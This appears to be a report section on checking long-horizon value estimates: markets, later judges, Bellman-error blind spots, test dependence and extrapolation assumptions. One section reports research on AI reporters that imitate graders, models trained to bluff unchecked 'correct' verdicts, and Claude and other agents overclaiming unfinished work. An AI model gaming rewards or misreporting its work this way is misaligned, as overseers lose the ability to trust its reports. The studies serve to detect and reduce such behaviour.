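Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their design on people, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, had tried a simpler version. Six participants received random draws from an urn and bet on its share of black balls. Ten markets paid according to the true share, and ten self-resolving markets paid according to their own price at a random closing time. The self-resolving markets had a lower mean squared error, 0.012 compared with 0.033, but almost all of the difference came from one round. Without that round, the errors are about 0.013 and 0.014. The study suggests that people can bet on the question asked even when the market's own price determines their payout, but no participant had a reason to manipulate the price, and all of them received direct evidence about the urn.

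### Waiting for a better-informed judge

Another substitute is to have a judge score the estimate years later, when early results, similar projects elsewhere and newer research are available. Karger and colleagues compared forecasts from their COVID-19 tournament with later studies. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a European study also found limits on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But they had ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Those studies mostly examined looser orders than the one in the tournament, so the comparison did not settle whether the forecasters were right about it.

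A judge who still cannot see the final outcome has to estimate the remaining value, and may overlook the same things as the original estimator. Suppose a dam will be worth 30 million in its first 20 years and 20 million afterwards, because silt will fill the reservoir. Estimator A overlooks the silt and predicts 40 and 60 million. Estimator B correctly predicts 30 and 20 million. After 20 years, a judge who also overlooks the silt sees that the dam has been worth a quarter less than A predicted, and so cuts A's second figure by a quarter too, to 45 million.

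| | First 20 years | Later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Estimator B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge after 20 years | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| True value | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The judge finds A 25 million too high and B 25 million too low, so B, which was correct, gets the same score as A, which was double the true value. A judge who knew about silt from older dams would have done better. It therefore helps to choose not only later judges but also judges with different evidence and methods.

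### When agreement is evidence of truth

All these scores measure agreement, and people often have to work to achieve it. How much that reveals about the truth depends on where the errors come from. Suppose two teams estimate a risk, and each team's error has a part they share, with a standard deviation of s, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of u. Then

typical gap between the teams = √2 × u

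typical error of their average = √(s² + u²/2)

If u is 2 percentage points and s is 10, the teams typically differ by less than 3 points while their average is off by about 10. More teams or larger prizes can reduce the effect of u but may leave s unchanged. The two COVID-19 teams never communicated, but their members drew on published epidemiological models and news stories, which could have led both teams to the same mistake.

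Agreement between groups is better evidence when they use different data and methods, have nothing to gain from a particular answer, and have done well on similar questions that resolved. A tester can measure the shared error on short-term questions by including some that will resolve soon, without telling forecasters which ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes these scores as a supplement to accuracy on real outcomes.

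Disagreement between forecasters can reveal error even without outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of these figures is wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more.

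## Why an estimate can pass every test and still be wrong at the target horizon

Suppose a town is choosing a liner for its landfill. The liner saves 1 million a year, and twenty years of records from older sites show no leaks. It may never leak, or it may start to leak after thirty years and then cost the town a net 3 million a year. With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, the liner is worth 33.3 million in the first case and −20.1 million in the second. The records are the same in both cases, so any estimate that relies on them alone gives the same number for both and must be wrong by at least 26.7 million in one of them.

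### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument has four premises:

1. The tests use only what people could observe up to the tested horizon.
2. If two possible worlds look the same up to that point, every test gives the same result in both.
3. Either world could be the real one.
4. The later values differ by enough to change the decision.

If all four hold, the town cannot use any test to find out which value is right, even with more data from the same twenty years.

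Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Premise 1 fails if somebody finds older sites, or if an AI estimator contains information that doesn't appear in its answers. People who argue that the world follows stable rules or a known mechanism are disputing premise 3, and those who argue that effects fade or change slowly are disputing premise 4.

This argument doesn't cast the same doubt on tomorrow's sunrise, because a forecaster of sunrises can check thousands of earlier one-day forecasts, whereas the town has no fifty-year results for this liner. The argument also doesn't imply that a leak is likely. If the town puts the chance at 10%, the liner is still worth 28 million on average, and it remains worth buying unless the chance is above 62%. But the town has to get that probability from its knowledge of plastics and soil, because the leak-free records fit a liner that will leak and one that won't equally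 well.

### Wrong values with no Bellman error

The one-step check has an exact version of this problem. Let v(t) be the correct value at step t along a path, and add a term that grows at the rate at which discounting shrinks it:

V(t) = v(t) + c·γ^(−t)

The correct part satisfies the Bellman equation, so the Bellman error of V comes only from the added term:

c·γ^(−t) − γ × c·γ^(−(t+1)) = 0

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate behaves like this:

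| Step | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the value | 1.0 | 2.7 | 152 | about 23,000 |
| Bellman error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a term can be added to or subtracted from a value estimate without producing any Bellman error, an estimator could add it to one action's value and subtract it from another's, which could reverse the order of the two actions.

*Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (2020) gives a simple example in which a process moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 and so on, and never earns anything. The true value is zero everywhere, but r/γ^x also satisfies the Bellman equation at every state x, for any number r. Zero is the only bounded solution. Van der Laan and Kallus likewise describe the true value function as the unique bounded solution. The earlier statement that zero Bellman error in every state proves an estimate correct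 therefore holds only when values are bounded.

In practice, an estimate often violates this condition too late for a test to catch it. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. When the true value is zero, the estimate in the table first exceeds this limit at step 459, so a tester whose records stop at step 100 sees nothing suspicious.

Such records also lack the next state, just as the ferry's records lacked its time in dock. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the policy can reach even one state-action pair missing from the records, infinitely many wrong value functions can have zero Bellman error on all the recorded data.

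The true value at any one step would determine c, but that value depends on everything that happens later, so the tester needs information about the far end of the path.

Without discounting, an estimate can satisfy its Bellman equation exactly and still be wrong. A failed project that can never recover and earns nothing has a true value of zero, but its Bellman equation is V = 0 + V, which any number satisfies. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) shows that such false solutions can lead to worse actions, and that setting the value of these dead ends to zero leaves only the correct solution. This works when designers can recognise the dead ends.

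Economists call the extra term a bubble. *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets* (2024) divides an asset's price into the present value of its dividends and a part that people pay only because they expect to resell. Each year's price can be consistent with the next year's while both are far above what the dividends justify. Only a condition on the distant future rules this out, namely that the present value of the resale price shrinks to zero as the resale date moves further away.

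### How early and late outcomes come apart

Early gains can hide slow harms. Suppose an irrigation scheme raises harvests by 20% at first, but salt in the water reduces the gain by 1 percentage point a year. After 20 years the gain is gone, and after 40 the losses have cancelled all the earlier benefit. If weather moves the measured gain by about 15 points from year to year, a ten-year trial estimates the trend with a standard error of 1.7 points a year, which is too imprecise to detect the decline. Facebook's feed with fewer quality terms also looked good early and bad later. Choosing plans by their estimates makes this worse, as in the optimiser's curse, because a plan whose harms all come late looks better than it is and so is more likely to be chosen.

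**Thresholds and irreversible steps.** A coastal town pumps groundwater, and its water table, which starts 5 metres above sea level, falls by 20 centimetres a year. The water stays drinkable for about 25 years, until seawater enters the wells and ruins them for decades. Water-quality tests over the first 20 years would give no warning of this, but measurements of the water table would.

The link between early and late outcomes can change over time. A forester uses the height of five-year-old trees to predict how much timber they will yield at forty. This worked for trees planted in the 1970s, but in a drier climate, the fastest-growing young trees may be the ones that need the most water and die first.

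**Rare events missing from the record.** A dam's owner saves 0.5 million a year by not maintaining the spillway, but a storm with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring each year would then cause 150 million in damage. The expected loss of 0.75 million a year exceeds the savings, so the policy is bad. There is an 86% chance that thirty years of records contain no such storm and show only the savings.

### Why five passed tests may count as one

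Suppose estimates that are right at the target horizon pass each test 90% of the time, and wrong ones pass 50% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that an estimate is right by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Five independent passes multiply the odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19. But if the first result determines the rest, five passes multiply the odds by only 1.8.

| Chance that the estimate is right after passing | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests |
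|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 64% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Fully dependent tests | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Independent tests, but 20% of wrong estimates have a flaw that none can detect | 61% | 80% | 83% |

The last row covers flaws such as a harm that begins after the tested horizon. For these flaws, the chance never rises above 83%, however many tests the estimate passes.

Tests may be dependent because they share data. If a tester checks the calibration, proxies and backtests of a pension forecast on records from 1990 to 2020, all three tests reflect the same thirty years of interest rates and migration. Tests may also share an assumption, such as that future pensioners will resemble past ones. Finally, testers tend to choose cases that are easy to score. Reforms with clear results within ten years may be the ones without slow side effects, so adding more of them would still leave those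 effects untested.

Weak tests add little evidence even when they are independent. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies' checks of their proxies often have little power to detect broken assumptions, partly because few experiments run for long. If wrong estimates pass a test 80% of the time instead of 50%, five independent tests provide only as much evidence as one did before.

### AI estimators trained on questions that people can check

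A tester of an AI estimator also has to ask whether it answers uncheckable questions the same way it answers checkable ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening. Its trainers can use only situations simple enough for them to know the right answer.

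Training the reporter could produce a translator, which reports what the AI has worked out, or an imitator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in training. But if a thief fools the camera in a way no person could notice, the translator reports the theft, while the imitator reports that the diamond is safe. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the imitator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

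An AI trained on forecasts that resolve within a year could learn to give its best prediction or to give whatever answer its graders will reward. If the graders check the outcomes, both lead to the same answers on one-year questions. On a question about 2060, an AI that learned to give the rewarded answer may give the one that sounds most convincing today.

Good one-year scores don't show whether training has produced an AI that will report its best estimate of traffic in 2060 or one that will tell the graders what they want to hear. There is still a reasonable case for optimism, because an AI that predicts next year's traffic by modelling how people choose where to live may be able to use the same model for 2060, and reporting the result could be simpler than working out what would please the graders.

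Some recent results are encouraging:

- Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasting questions also improved a model's calibration on other popular benchmarks.
- *h1* (2025) trained a model on chains of easy maths problems. Its score on AIME 2024, a much harder competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%.
- *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained a model without any correct answers, by looking for labels that fit together. On a task of predicting gender, it reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct answers, while people managed only 60%. But when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because that idea of quality meant nothing to the model.

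All of these studies needed correct answers to measure success, even if the model never saw them. So they couldn't include questions whose answers nobody knows, and those questions may differ in important ways from the ones tested.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for methods that train models on easy questions or without answers. No method reliably did well. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the question was whether a political statement was factually correct, most methods' answers followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy.

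The tests also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no factual answer. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but all of them were about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths. A forecaster with this fault would sound equally sure about 2027 and 2060. The tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 without written reasoning, and the mixture of maths and politics was artificial. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often current models fail, but they do show that standard benchmarks can miss these failures.

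Training can also make an AI less honest about what nobody can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied small models that judge whether a computer program is correct. A model can claim that the program has a bug and give an input that triggers it, which a test can confirm. It can also claim that the program is correct, which the experiment's reward never checks. Passing tests that look for errors shows only that they found none, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes.

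Suppose a confirmed bug pays r, the model's attempts to find one succeed with probability p, and "correct" always pays b. On a faulty program, an honest attempt pays more on average when

p × r > b

If p is 0.7 and r is 1, bluffing earns more reward than honesty whenever b is above 0.7. Across two code models, logic puzzles and maths problems that a model could decline to answer, the model never ended up mostly bluffing in runs where honesty earned more at the start. When bluffing earned more at the start, models usually learned to bluff unless they got better at finding valid answers quickly enough. Setting the reward for bugs too high also caused errors. When the expected reward for a bug was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

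An AI adviser would face similar incentives if its trainers rewarded the claim "this plan will still be beneficial in 2060" without checking it, but rewarded warnings only when an early failure confirmed them. The experiment suggests that trainers can reduce bluffing by setting the rewards carefully, but they need to know how often honest attempts succeed.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, before the training in which the model learned to bluff. On one set of logic puzzles, the probe could still identify the right answer after that training. This is one way to attack premise 1, because the model contained evidence that its answers no longer provided.

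Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related approach that uses pairs of situations where the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The imitator can only give the same answer in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. Both approaches help only if the AI has information that distinguishes the two situations, so neither can recover a fact about 2060 that the AI has no information about.

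Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have since been replaced. The models often oversold unfinished work, mostly on tasks that were large or hard to check, and their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers too. The post suggests that poor grading of such tasks in training causes the problem. It gives a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on similar work, but predicts that it will persist where even experts struggle to judge the result.

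*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, found that agents' overall quality scores were a poor guide to how honestly they reported results. It recorded overclaiming in 9.7% of assessments of gpt-5.6-luna and 32.6% of assessments of claude-opus-5, although their average quality scores differed by only 0.16 points.

### Assumptions that license extrapolation

Extrapolation can still be reasonable, but it needs an assumption about what happens after the tested horizon, and some assumptions give useful limits. Suppose a programme was worth 2 million in its tenth year, the last year measured, and γ is 0.97. The table gives the value of all later years, discounted to year ten.

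| Assumption about later years | Later value (millions) |
|---|---|
| Each year brings between −10 and 10 million | −323 to 323 |
| The effect never becomes harmful | 0 or more |
| The effect changes by at most 0.05 million a year | 10.8 to 118.6 |
| The effect shrinks by at least 20% a year without changing sign | 0 to 6.9 |
| The effect stays at 2 million a year | 64.7 |

**Stationarity** means that the rules governing each step don't change over time. If it holds and the records cover every relevant state, a tester can learn the rules from short records and apply them at any horizon. If the only error is in each step's expected reward, and it is at most δ, the value estimate is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 33δ here.

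A weaker assumption is often enough to estimate a treatment's effect. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) allows outcomes to change over time as long as they change by the same amount for treated and untreated people. For example, if a recession lowers employment by 8 percentage points in both groups, the effect of job training stays the same.

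The treatment must also stay the same, or the calculation must explicitly account for it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) shows that the usual proxy methods are biased for treatments that continue, unless the later treatment has no direct effect. A pupil's test scores after one year of tutoring may predict the lasting benefit of that year, but they don't include what nine more years would add.

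Sign reversals are rare among the experiments that Sigerson and colleagues discuss, which gives stationarity some support, at least for websites over months. But they also cite an experiment that deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users searched more at first to complete the same tasks, then gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

A tester can check stationarity by comparing the step-by-step rates in different parts of the record, but this takes a lot of data when events are rare. If each half of the record covers 1,000 machine-years and the failure rate in the first half is 1%, the rate in the second half would have to be more than double that before the difference reached two standard errors.

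**Fading effects** limit how much can happen later. If an effect was last measured at e per year and each year retains at most a fraction ρ of the previous year's effect, the later value is at most

e × γρ/(1 − γρ)

If the effect shrinks by 20% a year, ρ is 0.8 and the limit is 6.9 million, but the limit rises to 23.5 million if the effect shrinks by only 5% a year.

Medical researchers use a similar argument to get a lower limit. *Can we detect treatment effect waning from time-to-event data?* (2025) assumes that a treatment never harms patients, so its worst case is that survival after the trial ends is the same with and without the treatment. If patients gained an average of 0.3 years of life during the trial, their lifetime gain is then at least 0.3 years. The assumption excludes slow harms, so it needs separate evidence.

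An effect may also settle at a lasting level. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily activity takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, the effect measured at the end of a six-month experiment will be about 98% of its long-run size.

The obvious test is to see whether effects faded in older experiments, but this can mislead when people leave the group under study. Vikström, Ridder and Weidner (2017), in *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions*, show that random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. Suppose half of unemployed people have a 40% chance of finding work each month and half have a 10% chance, and training doubles both:

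| Share of those still unemployed who find work | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| With training | 50% | 32% | 24% |

The effect seems to fade even though training still doubles everyone's chance of finding work, because the people most likely to find work leave the trained group sooner and those who remain are harder to place. Vikström and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the later effects instead of a single number, and further assumptions can narrow that range.

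Knowing the mechanism behind an outcome rules out many of the ways an estimate could pass every test and still be wrong. Physicists can measure the half-life of caesium-137, about 30 years, without waiting 30 years, and predict that about 0.1% will remain after 300. An error of 1% in the half-life changes that remainder by only about 7%. But the half-life can't be used to predict whether the storage container will last, which depends on other mechanisms.

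*survextrap* (2023), a software package for extending survival estimates beyond a trial, includes an example based on a five-year trial of the cancer drug cetuximab. The drug works by strengthening radiotherapy, and most deaths from the cancer occur in the first five or six years, so earlier researchers judged, with some uncertainty, that its effect would disappear by about year six. The analysis compares survival over 20 years under three assumptions about what happens after the trial, so a decision-maker can see how much depends on that judgement.

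Researchers can test a mechanism by checking each step separately or by speeding up the whole process, for example by heating a landfill liner so that it ages faster. This heat test is useful only if heat causes the same kind of damage as time does.

**Bounded drift** means that the effect can change by at most δ a year after the last measurement. The later value then differs from a constant projection by at most

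δ × γ/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.97, the error can reach about 1,078 times δ, so a drift of only 0.05 million a year allows an error of up to 54 million. The later value is certain to be positive only if δ is less than e(1 − γ), which is 0.06 million a year here. At γ = 0.99, that limit falls to 0.02 million a year because more of the value lies in distant years.

A tester can measure how quickly similar effects changed in older programmes and count how often they exceeded the proposed limit. Those programmes must have run long enough for sudden changes to appear. In the coastal wells, water quality hardly changed for 25 years, so a limit estimated from those years would have failed as soon as the seawater arrived.
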